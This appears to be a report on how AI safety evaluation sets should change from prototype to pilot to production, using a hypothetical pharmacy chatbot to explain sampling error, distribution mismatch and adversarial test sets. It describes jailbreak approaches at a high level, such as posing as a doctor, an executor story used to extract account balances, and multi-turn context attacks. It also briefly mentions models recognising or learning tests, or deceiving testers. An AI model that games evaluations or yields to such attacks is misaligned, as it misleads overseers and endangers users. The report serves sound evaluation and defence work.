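# How safety evaluation sets should change from prototype to pilot to production

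## What a safety evaluation set contains and what each gate decides

A safety evaluation set is a collection of test inputs, with rules for grading the responses, that developers use to judge whether an AI system behaves safely enough for wider use. Companies that build products on language models (programs that produce text in reply to text) usually widen access in steps. The developers try the system first, then a limited group of users tries it while the developers monitor it, and then it opens to everyone. Test results help decide whether to take each step. Inputs that test the system well at one step can test it poorly at the next, because different people are using it and the developers know more about what those people type. The kinds of input in the set, and their proportions, therefore have to change as access widens.

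*Building strong safety evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, not its capabilities. Harm can occur even when the user has no bad intent. In one of Anthropic's examples, a person asks for the right dose of a drug, and a wrong answer could injure them.

### A chatbot for a pharmacy chain

A hypothetical pharmacy chain wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about medicines. The chatbot consists of a language model, written instructions from the chain, a search tool that fetches medicine leaflets, and a filter that blocks some replies. Under its rules, the chatbot must not recommend a dose above the leaflet's maximum or help anyone get a prescription medicine without a prescription. If a customer reports an overdose, it must send them to emergency care.

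The chatbot has three kinds of conversation. Some customers ask a single question, such as whether to take a tablet with food. Others have long conversations, in which the safe answer may depend on something the customer typed much earlier. For example, a customer might mention taking warfarin, a blood thinner, and twenty messages later ask what to take for a sore back. Ibuprofen, a common choice for back pain, raises the risk of bleeding in people on warfarin. In the third kind, people try to get around the chatbot's rules, for instance by posing as a doctor. Each kind is called a stratum, and the developers measure its failure rate separately.

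OpenAI's own test sets give some support for treating long conversations as a stratum. In the GPT-5 system card, its report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI said it would soon stop publishing results on an older evaluation set and rely on a harder one, in which conversations run over many rounds of message and reply. The contents of a later safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), list tests of jailbreaks (inputs that try to make a model break its rules) separately from tests of jailbreaks spread over several rounds.

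### Items, graders and failure rates

An item is one test, made up of an input and a criterion for a good response. Anthropic calls this a task in its guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, and considers a task good if two experts in the subject would independently reach the same verdict. For the pharmacy chatbot, an item might contain one question or a whole conversation up to the customer's latest message. Language models can answer the same input differently each time, so developers often run several attempts, or trials, on each item. Anthropic calculates that a system that succeeds in 75% of trials has about a 42% chance (0.75³) of succeeding in three out of three. So a single pass on the warfarin conversation is weak evidence that the next customer in that position will get a safe answer.

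The grader is the person or program that applies the criterion. Simple code can check whether a reply contains the emergency number. This check is cheap and repeatable, but it rejects good replies that use other words. A second language model can judge free text against written instructions, but its judgements need to be checked against people's. Pharmacists would be the best judges of the chatbot's replies, but also the slowest and most expensive.

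Whichever grader the chain picks has to apply the chain's own rules. In *Measuring What Matters*, an account of chatbot testing at Singapore's government technology agency, Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) give the example of a refund chatbot whose owner wants it never to discuss self-harm. A general-purpose safety classifier would pass a kind and harmless reply about self-harm, even though the reply breaks the owner's rule. They advise developers to test the grader too, ideally against human judgements, because its errors directly affect the evaluation's result.

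The failure rate is the share of responses in a specified evaluation set or stream of use that break a specified safety rule. Goh and colleagues report its complement, a safety score, which is the number of safe responses divided by the number of prompts. When every prompt is an attack, researchers usually call the failure rate the attack success rate.

The definition needs the word "stated" because, as Kaur (2026) explains in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a harm rate depends on how testers try to provoke the harm, score it and sample the inputs, as well as on the model. A stricter grader that flags borderline replies will raise the rate even if the model hasn't changed. An evaluation should also state what was tested. Goh and colleagues send each prompt through the whole application and look only at the output, because instructions, search tools and filters can all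 change how safely a model behaves. A good result for the language model alone would not show that the pharmacy's chatbot is safe.

### The three gates

A gate is a point at which test results help decide whether a system moves to wider use. In this report, each gate is named after the stage the system has reached at that point.

| Gate | Who uses the system | Where new tests can come from | What the results help decide |
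|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | The developers only | Experts' questions, records of older services, failures seen in development | Whether to start a pilot, and with which safeguards |
| Pilot | A limited and watched group | Pilot conversations, reviewers' notes, complaints | Whether to open the system to general use |
| Production | The general public | Live conversations, user reports, incidents | Whether to release each new version, and whether to restrict or withdraw the current one |

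At the prototype gate, developers have no deployment distribution to study, meaning no record of the mix of inputs the system receives in use. The pharmacy chain can ask its staff what customers want to know at the counter, but people may type things to a machine that they would never say to a pharmacist. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple items drawn from real failures, because early changes to a system tend to have effects large enough for a few tests to detect. That advice is about improving a system, and fifty such items would give the chain little idea of how often its chatbot would fail in a pilot.

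The pilot provides the first real conversations, but with people the chain has selected. These are customers of a few branches who agreed to take part and know that a pharmacist reads along, so they may be more patient and less inclined to attack the chatbot than the general public. Pilot logs represent the pilot's users well, but the more those users differ from the public, the less well the logs represent production.

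Evidence improves after launch, but problems then reach users before developers hear of them. Anthropic assigns automated tests to the period before launch and to every later change, and adds monitoring of live use after launch, when it can pick up shifts in what users ask. User complaints are few and lean towards severe failures. The chain goes through the production gate again each time it switches to a new language model or rewrites the chatbot's instructions.

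Each of these decisions involves more than pass or fail. Anthropic uses safety evaluations to decide whether a model is ready, which safeguards ship with it, and what its next round of safety training should address. Goh and colleagues found no general figure for "safe enough" and suggest that an organisation use its first results as a baseline. They note that risk remains even with a perfect score, and argue that a poor score need not rule out release, since measures outside the model, such as making users log in, can reduce attacks. They tested two chatbots before public release, which gave the product teams time to fix problems. If the pharmacy's chatbot did badly on attempts to get around its rules, the chain could limit the pilot to customers with an account.

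### Five kinds of item

Developers draw a **representative sample** at random from the deployment distribution, or weight it to match. In production, the pharmacy chain would pick real conversations at random, including routine ones. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* lists failure to faithfully reproduce production traffic as a design fault in an evaluation set. That rule would be too strict if applied to every item, since OpenAI also recommends including edge cases and adversarial cases, which may be rare in real traffic.

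**Adversarial set.** Testers choose these inputs because they are likely to make the system fail. Many come from a red team, a group that searches for weaknesses. Others come from templates. Goh and colleagues, for example, wrote or collected 1,600 basic prompts and applied attack templates to them to produce 33,600 more. Variants of one prompt can fail together, so a count of that size can give false confidence. Adversarial inputs can also come from users who may have meant no harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports results on a set, introduced for earlier models, that was built around difficult production conversations that the company's models at the time did not yet handle well.

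The **regression set** tests failures that developers have already found and fixed, and they rerun it after every change. If the prototype recommends ibuprofen in the warfarin conversation, the developers fix the fault and add that conversation to the set, and new versions of the chatbot have to pass it. Anthropic expects a pass rate of nearly 100% on regression tests, so any drop signals that something has broken. Because the items were chosen from failures already fixed, a high score is no evidence about failures the developers have yet to find.

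A **held-out set** contains tests that nobody has used to train, tune or fix the system. The label describes how developers treat an item, so a representative sample or an adversarial set can also be held out. One of Kaur's conditions for a sound evaluation is that a pass should be evidence of underlying safety, and a system that has learned the particular test can pass without being safe. Once a developer fixes the system in response to a failed item, that item belongs in the regression set and a new one has to replace it. Holding items out does not stop a model from recognising that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), which may change its behaviour even on new inputs.

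**Harmless requests that look risky.** These items catch needless refusals. Without them, a model that refused everything would get the highest score, as Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) points out. The safety index it introduces for language models combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, and gives refusals more weight. That weighting suits an index that covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It would suit a pharmacy chain less well, because "How many of these tablets are too many?" may come from a worried parent, and a refusal could delay help for a child. The chain would do better to report needless refusals separately.

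Anthropic had a version of the same problem outside safety, when it tested whether Claude, its language model, searched the web at the right times. A model that searches for almost everything will score well on tests that only check whether it searches when it should. Anthropic's engineers therefore wrote some items that needed a search and some that didn't.

### Estimating how often a system fails, and finding out how

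Developers want to use safety evaluation sets to estimate how often failures happen in use and to find failures that nobody knew of. A set built for one purpose serves the other badly.

Suppose a bank's chatbot has a single flaw: it reveals an account's balance to anyone who claims to be the executor of the owner's will. Of 100,000 conversations in a month, 50 contain that claim, so the failure rate in use is 0.05%. A random sample of 500 conversations has about a 78% chance of including none of the 50. The bank would then estimate a failure rate of zero, which is close to the true rate, but it would not discover the flaw. Now suppose that testers write 200 impersonation attempts, 40 of which use the executor story. They find the flaw, but they record a failure rate of 20%, which is 400 times the rate in use. If 80 of the 200 attempts had used the story, they would have recorded 40%, even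 though the chatbot and its customers were the same.

The 20% reflects the testers' choices as much as the chatbot's behavior. Kaur requires any evaluation's inputs to represent the deployment distribution, and an adversarial set deliberately does not. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations go wrong, reaches the same view of red teaming, which changes the mix of tests as new attacks turn up. A determined attacker's high success rate may not describe the risk to ordinary users. The system may also resist most of one set of prompts and still fail against other attacks.

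The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no risks does not mean the risk is low, particularly when a red team has had little access or few resources. The results also vary with who is on the team, what instructions they have and how many rounds of attack they make.

A fixed set of prompts written in advance can also miss failures that nobody foresaw, since somebody had to think of each prompt. Microsoft's AI red team argues in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that benchmarks measure harms people already have in mind, while a new ability, such as greater skill at persuasion, may bring harms that no existing dataset covers. A random sample of real conversations can reveal a common failure that no tester foresaw, provided the grader recognises it. Rare failures call for a deliberate search, because a random sample may not include them.

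Developers can use what a search finds to design later measurements. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites Anthropic's description of red teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can come before automated, quantitative tests. In the bank's case, the developers could use the testers' discovery to write a set of test items in which a customer claims to be an executor, then check whether a repair works. To learn how much the flaw matters in use, they would still have to find out how often customers make that claim.

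OpenAI reports the two kinds of result separately in the GPT-5.5 system card, with one evaluation on challenging prompts and another on representative prompts. It states that error rates on the challenging set do not represent average production traffic. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) similarly distinguishes between fixed tests for known risks, observation of models during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which testers deliberately stress a model.

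## Statistical theory: why a larger test set can give false confidence

When developers use a test set to estimate how often a chatbot fails in use, the estimate can be wrong for two reasons. The tests may turn up more or fewer failures than usual by chance, which is called sampling error. They may also differ in kind from what users type, which is called distribution mismatch. Running more tests of the same kind reduces sampling error but not the mismatch. It also shrinks the reported margin of error, because the usual formula for that margin uses the number of tests and doesn't account for where they came from. Developers can therefore become more confident in an estimate that is still wrong.

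The error of an estimated failure rate is the sum of the two parts:

error = sampling error + mismatch

Sampling error is the difference between the failure rate the developers observed and the rate they would observe if they ran such tests forever. Its typical size is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the long-run rate and n is the number of independent tests, so halving it takes four times as many tests. Mismatch, the difference between the long-run rate on the tests and the failure rate in use, does not depend on n.

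### The pharmacy chatbot's true failure rate

Suppose that the pharmacy chain's chatbot has the following shares of use and failure rates, although the chain does not know them.

| Kind of conversation | Share of use | Failure rate | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single questions | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Long conversations | 8% | 2% | 0.16% |
| Attempts to get around the rules | 2% | 10% | 0.20% |

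The overall failure rate, R, weights each stratum's failure rate by its share of use:

R = sum of (share of use × failure rate) = 0.09% + 0.16% + 0.20% = 0.45%

About one conversation in 220 therefore breaks a rule. Attempts to get around the rules make up 2% of conversations but cause 44% of the failures, so the overall rate depends heavily on how common they are. If they made up only 0.2% of conversations in the pilot, with single questions making up the difference, the pilot's failure rate would be 0.27%. It would rise to 0.45% on general release even if the chatbot stayed the same.

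### What a run of passes can show

Many safety evaluations find no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Under this "rule of three", developers who see no failures in n independent tests can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate on tests of that kind is below about 3/n. Kaur, who traces the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, calculates that 520 prompts with no harmful reply give an upper bound of 0.57%.

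The more familiar margin of error, two standard errors either side of the estimate, breaks down here. With no failures the estimated standard error is zero, so the formula gives a margin of zero even after five tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such margins for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the formula when samples are large.)

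Suppose the chain tests 200 single questions and finds no failures, which has about an 82% chance of happening. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the failure rate for single questions. The chatbot's overall failure rate is 0.45%, so if the chain quoted 1.5% as a limit for the whole chatbot, it would be correct only by luck. The bound is above the overall rate only because the test set is so small.

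The chain then tests 10,000 single questions and finds 10 failures. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. This is accurate for single questions but wrong for the chatbot, whose true failure rate is more than twice the upper limit. With 100,000 single questions and 100 failures, the interval would narrow to about 0.08% to 0.12%, and its upper limit would be even further from the chatbot's true rate.

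Kaur argues that the failures may all lie among inputs that users send often but the tests almost never include. A clean result therefore puts no upper limit on harm in use unless the developers can justify an assumption that links the tests to real use. To check that assumption for public test sets, Kaur compared two well-known collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from real users. On measures of shared wording and meaning, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The comparison covers only ordinary use. The two collections might still resemble what real attackers type, and Kaur knows of no large public record of attacks that could be used to check this.

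A clean result can still be strong evidence about the kind of input the developers tested. If 1% of replies to such prompts were harmful, 520 independent prompts would all pass only 0.5% of the time. At a rate of 0.01%, they would all pass about 95% of the time, so passing would be very little evidence against that rate. Kaur calculates that to keep the chance of a false all-clear below 5%, developers need 299 prompts if the harm rate they worry about is 1%, and about 30,000 if it is 0.01%. Comparing the harm rates of two versions of a system takes more prompts than putting an upper limit on the rate of one. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% with 80% probability takes about 3,700 prompts for each version.

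### Related tests and the effective sample size

These calculations all assume the tests are independent, but developers often write a few hundred prompts and have a language model paraphrase them. If the chatbot gives a dangerous answer to "Can I take two of these at once?", it will probably also give one to "Is it OK to double up on these?", so the second test adds little information.

Statisticians measure this with the within-group correlation, ρ. It is 0 if paraphrases of the same prompt fail independently and 1 if they always pass or fail together. For groups of m tests, the design effect and the effective sample size are:

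design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = n / design effect

Suppose a test set has 200 seed prompts with 50 paraphrases each, for 10,000 tests in total, and a within-group correlation of 0.8. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.8 = 40.2, so the effective sample size is about 250. Five paraphrases per prompt would already give 238, and no number of paraphrases could raise it above 250. If all 10,000 tests passed, a developer who treated them as independent would report an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate. Using the effective sample size gives a bound of about 1.2%, 40 times as high. Kaur warns that putting the effective sample size into formulas for independent tests is only a rough correction and prefers a statistical model that includes the correlation directly, though both methods widen the interval.

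Several answers to the same prompt form a group too. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. The company sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all, and reported that four prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% interval for the share of such prompts runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. Users are exposed to the rate per response, but a reader cannot work it out because the card does not give the number of harmful responses. According to the card, about half of the sampled responses to one of the four prompts went wrong, a sign of strong correlation within the group.

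Repeated answers do help show how the system handles one particular input. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single responses from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with the majority verdict on 20 responses to the same prompt. The single response agreed 92.5% of the time, and a majority of three agreed about 95% of the time. For the pharmacy chain, running the warfarin conversation 20 times is a good way to find out how the chatbot handles it. But a majority verdict would be a poor summary of the results, because a chatbot that recommended ibuprofen in three of the 20 runs would still count as safe.

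The 20 runs also give no information about other conversations. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, propose repeated sampling to describe a model's behaviour before and after release. They limit their results to the model, prompt and settings tested, and note that rare responses may never appear in the samples. They add that outsiders cannot verify whether repeated calls to a closed commercial model are independent.

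*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) handles the statistics of repeated responses well. It reports 9,000 responses per model from only 90 prompts and calculates uncertainty by resampling the prompts, so the repeats do not make the error bars artificially narrow. It then multiplies the failure rate by an expected number of queries to predict how many incidents will occur in use. That prediction holds only if users' queries fail as often, on average, as those 90 prompts, and collecting more responses to the same prompts cannot establish that.

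Attacks by human testers should be counted with the same care. A red-team expert may send a hundred messages, choosing each one based on the last reply. Kaur counts these as one trial because the messages depend on one another, and would count a second trial only if a different person started from scratch or the same procedure were rerun from scratch with a new random starting point.

### Meng's identity

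Survey statisticians have studied mismatch for much longer than AI developers have. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, asks whether to trust a small survey with a mediocre response rate or a huge set of self-reported records, and derives an exact formula for the error of a sample average:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the quantity in the population. Unlike in the design effect, ρ here is the data defect correlation, which is the correlation between a person's value and whether that person is in the sample. Random sampling keeps ρ close to zero, at around 1/√N in a population of N people, but it can be farther from zero when people choose whether to answer.

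Meng applies the formula to the 2016 US presidential election. As a rough guess, all the late polls together reached 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. Suppose the race was tied, and that 0.95% of Donald Trump's supporters answered, compared with 1.05% of everyone else. The combined poll would then put Trump at 47.5%. The correlation ρ would be only about −0.005, the size Meng estimated from a large election survey after the results were known. Yet the polls' average error would be as large as that of a random sample of about 400 people. A statistician who treated the 2.3 million people as a random sample would report a margin of error of 0.06 percentage points, but a realistic margin would be about 5 points. Meng uses the term "Big Data Paradox" for the way more data makes us more confident in a wrong answer.

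The formula gives a similar answer for the pharmacy. Suppose customers have a million conversations with the chatbot in a year, and the chain grades 10,000 of them, all single questions. It finds a failure rate of 0.1% when the true rate is 0.45%. Then ρ is again about −0.005, and the 10,000 conversations estimate the chatbot's overall failure rate about as accurately as 370 chosen at random would. Grading 100,000 single questions would be no more accurate, because the error would still be 0.35 percentage points.

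The chain could not discover this from its own test results. Meng explains that a sample includes only those who entered it, so it cannot by itself show how they differ from everyone else. Estimating ρ requires outside information, such as an election result. The formula also assumes that the sample comes from the population in question. Prompts that developers invent are not real conversations, so for them the weighted sum over strata is a better guide to the mismatch.

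*No Free Delivery Service* (2024), a mathematical study of data collected without a deliberate design, reports, much as Meng does, that adding more data is a very inefficient way to correct for poor sampling.

### The vaccination surveys

In 2021, US statisticians had an unusual chance to measure ρ, because large surveys were asking adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was counting the doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with the CDC's figures. By May, the Delphi–Facebook survey, with about 250,000 responses a week, overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse, with about 75,000 responses per round, was 14 points too high. A panel run by Axios and Ipsos, with about 1,000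 responses per round, was 4.2 points too high, and its 95% intervals contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

By one calculation, the Delphi–Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses in April were only as informative as fewer than 10 responses from a simple random sample. The survey recruited its respondents from active Facebook users. Even after weighting, it had too few people without a college degree, who were less likely to have had the vaccine. Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a list of addresses and lent tablets to people who had no internet at home.

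Meng co-wrote the paper, but the identity is algebra and does not need a survey to confirm it. The comparison adds evidence that ρ can be large enough to ruin a well-funded survey, even when its designers know about bias. The CDC's count also had errors, but a 5% error in it would still leave the Facebook survey at least 14 points too high. Small surveys can be inaccurate too. Two of three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues examined also missed the CDC's figure.

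Studies in other countries found similar errors. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys in India with official records. The average error was 37% in the larger survey, which had a median of 25,000 responses, and 14% in the smaller one, which had 2,700. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (2025) checked 34 surveys and found that 29 differed from the official vaccination rate by more than sampling error could explain. With sampling error alone, about two surveys would have differed by that much.

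In *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to an early version of the paper, the Facebook survey's designers Reinhart and Tibshirani accept that it overestimated vaccination but defend its use. They built it to detect changes over time and differences between places, which it can do as long as its bias stays roughly constant. In late March 2021, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate as accurately as the survey did, and many more at other times. Bradley and colleagues answer that the bias did not stay constant. The error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so the survey also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising.

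Both arguments apply when a developer reruns an unrepresentative test set on each new version of a system. The pharmacy's 10,000 single questions would reliably show whether a new version was worse at single questions. But suppose the new version halves the failure rate on single questions to 0.05% and doubles the rate in long conversations to 4%. The test set would show a large improvement, while the overall failure rate would rise from 0.45% to about 0.57%.

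Reinhart and Tibshirani also object that the identity does not account for wrong answers to the survey's questions. In a safety evaluation, the wrong answers come from the grader. If the chatbot fails in 0.45% of conversations, and an automated grader catches every failure but also flags 0.5% of safe conversations, the measured failure rate will be about 0.95%. Grading more conversations with the same grader would not lower that rate.

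### When developers fix a system until it passes

Even a representative test set loses its value if developers keep using it to decide what to change. The rule of three assumes that they finished the system before seeing any results.

Choosing a version because it passed the test can be enough to create false confidence. Suppose the chain tests its chatbot on 150 long conversations and will release it only if all 150 pass, which would give an upper bound of 2% on the failure rate with 95% confidence. A version with a true failure rate of 2% has about a 5% chance of passing. If it fails, the developers make a small change and try again. After 20 versions, none of them any safer than the first, there is a 63% chance that at least one has passed, assuming that each version's failures are independent of the others'. The chain would then report the 2% bound with 95% confidence, even though its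 procedure often passes a chatbot with a true failure rate of 2%. Developers usually also read the failed conversations and fix those failures, which makes a pass even more likely but may not improve other conversations.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrate the effect with artificial data. They gave each item 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no program could predict the labels with better than 50% accuracy. The training set and the held-out set each had 10,000 items. A simulated analyst selected attributes that correlated with the label in the training set, and kept only those that correlated in the same direction in the held-out set. A program using 500 of these attributes scored over 63% on the held-out set but only about 50% on fresh data. The usual margin of error for 10,000 independent items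 is about one percentage point, so the held-out score was wrong by about 13 times that margin.

AI companies run the same risk with the safety results in their system cards. Suppose a company runs a fixed set of tests on successive snapshots of a model during training, uses the results to adjust the training, and releases a snapshot that passes. The released model is bound to pass, because the company would have rejected it otherwise. The published scores could look the same whether the model is safe or has only learned the tests or recognised them as tests, so they do little to help a reader tell which is true. *EvalSafetyGap*, drawing on 373 studies, describes a similar problem across AI evaluation, where scores can rise as developers optimise for them while the property they stand for remains uncertain.

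This argument applies less to a company whose testers keep inventing new attacks, because its developers cannot have fitted the model to tests that did not yet exist. But if the developers keep training until the best new attacks stop working, they have fitted the model to those attacks too. Results from earlier snapshots of the model can help, since a model that was learning to deceive its testers might have made detectable mistakes along the way. Held-out tests can also help if the company does not use them until the end.

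Dwork and colleagues offer a partial remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout that limits what developers learn from a held-out set. When a developer asks, for example, how accurate a new version is, the algorithm compares the answer on the training set with the answer on the held-out set. If the two are close, it returns the training-set answer, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out items. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out answer with random noise added. After it has done this a fixed number of times, it stops answering questions. In the experiment on random data, Thresholdout kept the reported accuracy close to the true 50%.

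Thresholdout would be awkward to use for safety testing because it protects the held-out set by giving developers only summary figures, and they normally want to read a failed conversation so that they can fix the fault. Its guarantees also assume that the held-out items are a random sample from the distribution that matters. If the pharmacy's held-out set contained only single questions, the algorithm could keep the estimate for single questions accurate for a long time without making it any more informative about long conversations.

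### What weighting and larger samples can repair

A test set can have a different mix of inputs from real use if the developers can correct for the difference. Suppose the chain tests 1,000 conversations from each of its three strata and finds 1, 20 and 100 failures, matching the true rates. Dividing the 121 failures by 3,000 tests gives 4%, about nine times the true overall rate. Multiplying each stratum's failure rate by its share of use and adding the results gives the true rate, 0.45%. The chain can therefore test many more attacks than it expects to meet, learn more about them, and still estimate the overall rate.

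Larger samples are useful in this design. The weighted estimate has a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. Most of that comes from the single questions, because they account for 90% of use and the chain found only one failure among them. Another 9,000 single questions would cut the standard error roughly in half. Adding single questions makes the estimate for the whole chatbot more precise when the other strata are also tested, but single questions could not correct that estimate on their own. The best way to divide a test budget therefore depends on what the developers are already testing.

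Weighting works only if the tests in each stratum resemble the real conversations in it. If the developers wrote their 1,000 long conversations themselves, and real customers change the subject more often or mention their medicines less clearly, the failure rate of 2% may be wrong, and multiplying it by the correct share will not correct it. The Census Bureau had this problem with its Household Pulse survey, which overestimated vaccination by more than ten percentage points even though the results were weighted by education and race, among other things. Bradley and colleagues conclude that weighting on characteristics the surveys had recorded could not explain or correct the errors they found.

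The shares also have to be right, because a chain that weights its results by the pilot's mix of conversations will estimate the pilot's failure rate rather than production's. Meng adds that highly variable weights can increase an estimate's error, so weighting helps only if it removes more bias than it adds noise. Forecasts of rare failures can be far off even when the test inputs are real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that one behaviour was 21 times as frequent in production as forecast.

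Neither weighting nor a larger sample can make up for a stratum with no tests. For example, customers might start sending photographs of pill packets, and these might come to make up 1% of conversations. If the chain never considered such photographs, it has no failure rate to multiply by that 1%. They could add anywhere from 0 to 1 percentage point to the chatbot's overall failure rate, which could therefore be anywhere between about 0.45% and 1.45%. Testing ten thousand more single questions would barely narrow that range. Testing 300 photograph conversations drawn at random from real ones would narrow it to about 0.01 percentage points, if the chatbot answered them all safely.

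## Experiments: adversarial test sets built from people's attacks

Developers cannot sample a kind of input they haven't thought of, such as the pharmacy customers' photographs, but they can ask people to break the system and keep the inputs that succeed. In experiments since 2019, attackers have found failures that ordinary test inputs miss. However, the failure rate on a set of attacks depends on which model the attackers faced, how varied the attacks are, and what the testers count as one attempt.

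### Attacks on successive versions of a system

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) asked paid online workers to defeat a classifier, a program that sorts messages into offensive and safe. The researchers had trained it on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The workers wrote messages they considered offensive, hoping the classifier would pass them as safe. Each worker could earn up to five points, with two tries per point. The researchers collected 1,000 successful messages, retrained the classifier on most of them, and had workers attack the new version. They ran three rounds of this. For comparison, they also collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who had no classifier to beat.

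Workers averaged 4.56 points against the original classifier, 2.56 against the first retrained version and 1.6 against the second. To succeed, they had to rely less on profanity and more on negation, figures of speech and knowledge of the world. Less than 3% of the successful attacks contained profanity, compared with about 18% of the ordinary offensive messages.

The researchers scored each classifier from 0 to 100 on F1, which is high only if the classifier catches most offensive messages and rarely flags safe ones. Training on 3,000 ordinary offensive messages instead of 1,000 raised the score on messages of that kind from 83.3 to 88.0, but raised the score on the third round of attacks only from 12.3 to 13.7. A classifier trained on all three rounds of attacks scored 59.9 on the third round, though its training data included other messages from that round, so the kinds of attack were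 familiar. It scored 83.7 on ordinary offensive messages, slightly below the 88.0 of the classifier trained on 3,000 of them.

In a further round, workers attacked the newest version by continuing a conversation. Their average score rose again, to 2.89 points, because they could now write replies that were offensive only in context. For example, "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmless on its own but not as an answer to "Should I hurt myself?" The classifier was still vulnerable to such replies after three rounds of training on single messages. This is a reason for the pharmacy chain to have testers attack long conversations separately, even after single-question attacks rarely succeed.

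These numbers don't measure how often real users would get past the classifier, because the workers were playing a game with rules and the researchers chose to include nine safe messages for every offensive one in each test set.

Three rounds may also be too few to judge the method. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds on a task unrelated to safety, deciding whether a sentence follows from a paragraph. In every round, one group of workers wrote 550 sentences without trying to fool a model, a second group tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after each round. The researchers then trained a model on each group's sentences and tested all three models on about 1,000 examples that experts had written without interacting with a model.

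For the first four rounds, the model trained on ordinary sentences performed best. By round 20, the model trained on attacks against the updated model made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary sentences, although each attack cost about twice as much to collect. The attacks against the updated model were also the most varied, while those against the unchanging model were about as varied as the ordinary sentences.

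The experiment gives developers some reason to let testers attack each new version of a system instead of reusing prompts collected against the prototype. The evidence is indirect because the experiment measured how useful the sentences were for training. The sentences were also all about the same ten paragraphs, and the three models did about equally well on two test sets with other material.

### Items chosen to defeat one model

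In 2021 Bowman and Dahl, and separately Phang and colleagues, argued that test items chosen to defeat one model don't represent real use and are unfair to later models. Wallace and colleagues relay part of this concern, that workers may write unnatural examples or focus on a narrow set of oddities that models find hard.

The classifier experiment supplies a clear case of the unfairness. The table gives each version's F1 score on the attacks from each round.

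| Classifier | Round 1 attacks | Round 2 attacks | Round 3 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrained after round 1 | 71.8 | 0 | 32.1 |
| Retrained after round 2 | 79.0 | 64.4 | 0 |
| Retrained after round 3 | 78.2 | 62.1 | 59.9 |

Dinan and colleagues point out that the zeros are by design, because they kept only messages that both the original classifier and the version under attack had missed. The version retrained after round 2 does better than its predecessor on round 1 attacks and on ordinary offensive messages. But on round 3 attacks it scores 0 and its predecessor scores 32.1, so a developer who compared the two on that set alone would pick the weaker one.

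Keeping only the successful attacks can also make a new model look safer than the old one when it isn't. Suppose that testers make 1,000 attacks on the pharmacy's chatbot, 100 of them succeed, and the chain keeps those 100 as its adversarial set. It then switches to a language model that is just as easy to break but has unrelated weaknesses. The new chatbot would fail on about 10 of the 100 items. The chain would see the failure rate fall from 100% to 10%, although about 100 of 1,000 new attacks would still succeed.

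Real models share many weaknesses, so the effect is usually smaller than that. Wallace and colleagues trained a newer model, which no worker had faced, on each of their three collections. It reached 83.1% accuracy with the ordinary sentences, 84.6% with the attacks on the unchanging model and 85.8% with the attacks on the updated one. The attacks still helped, but the gap between the two kinds of attack was narrower than for the original model.

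Developers can also reduce their dependence on one model by using several. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) describes a procedure in which a small group of development models turns a list of harmful goals into attack prompts, some of which are then selected for a benchmark. It reports that using information from several development models made the benchmark more effective. Developers can rerun such a procedure when a benchmark stops being useful. But the goals often come from existing benchmarks, in which case the new edition tests new attacks but covers harms that were already listed.

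An adversarial test set built by attacking one model can't fairly rank that model against another. Such sets are usually defended as a way to find failures, not to estimate failure rates, but that defence doesn't apply when a developer uses them to compare models. For a fair ranking, testers could spend equal time attacking each model from scratch, or use items that were not collected by attacking either one.

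### Safety prompts and real requests

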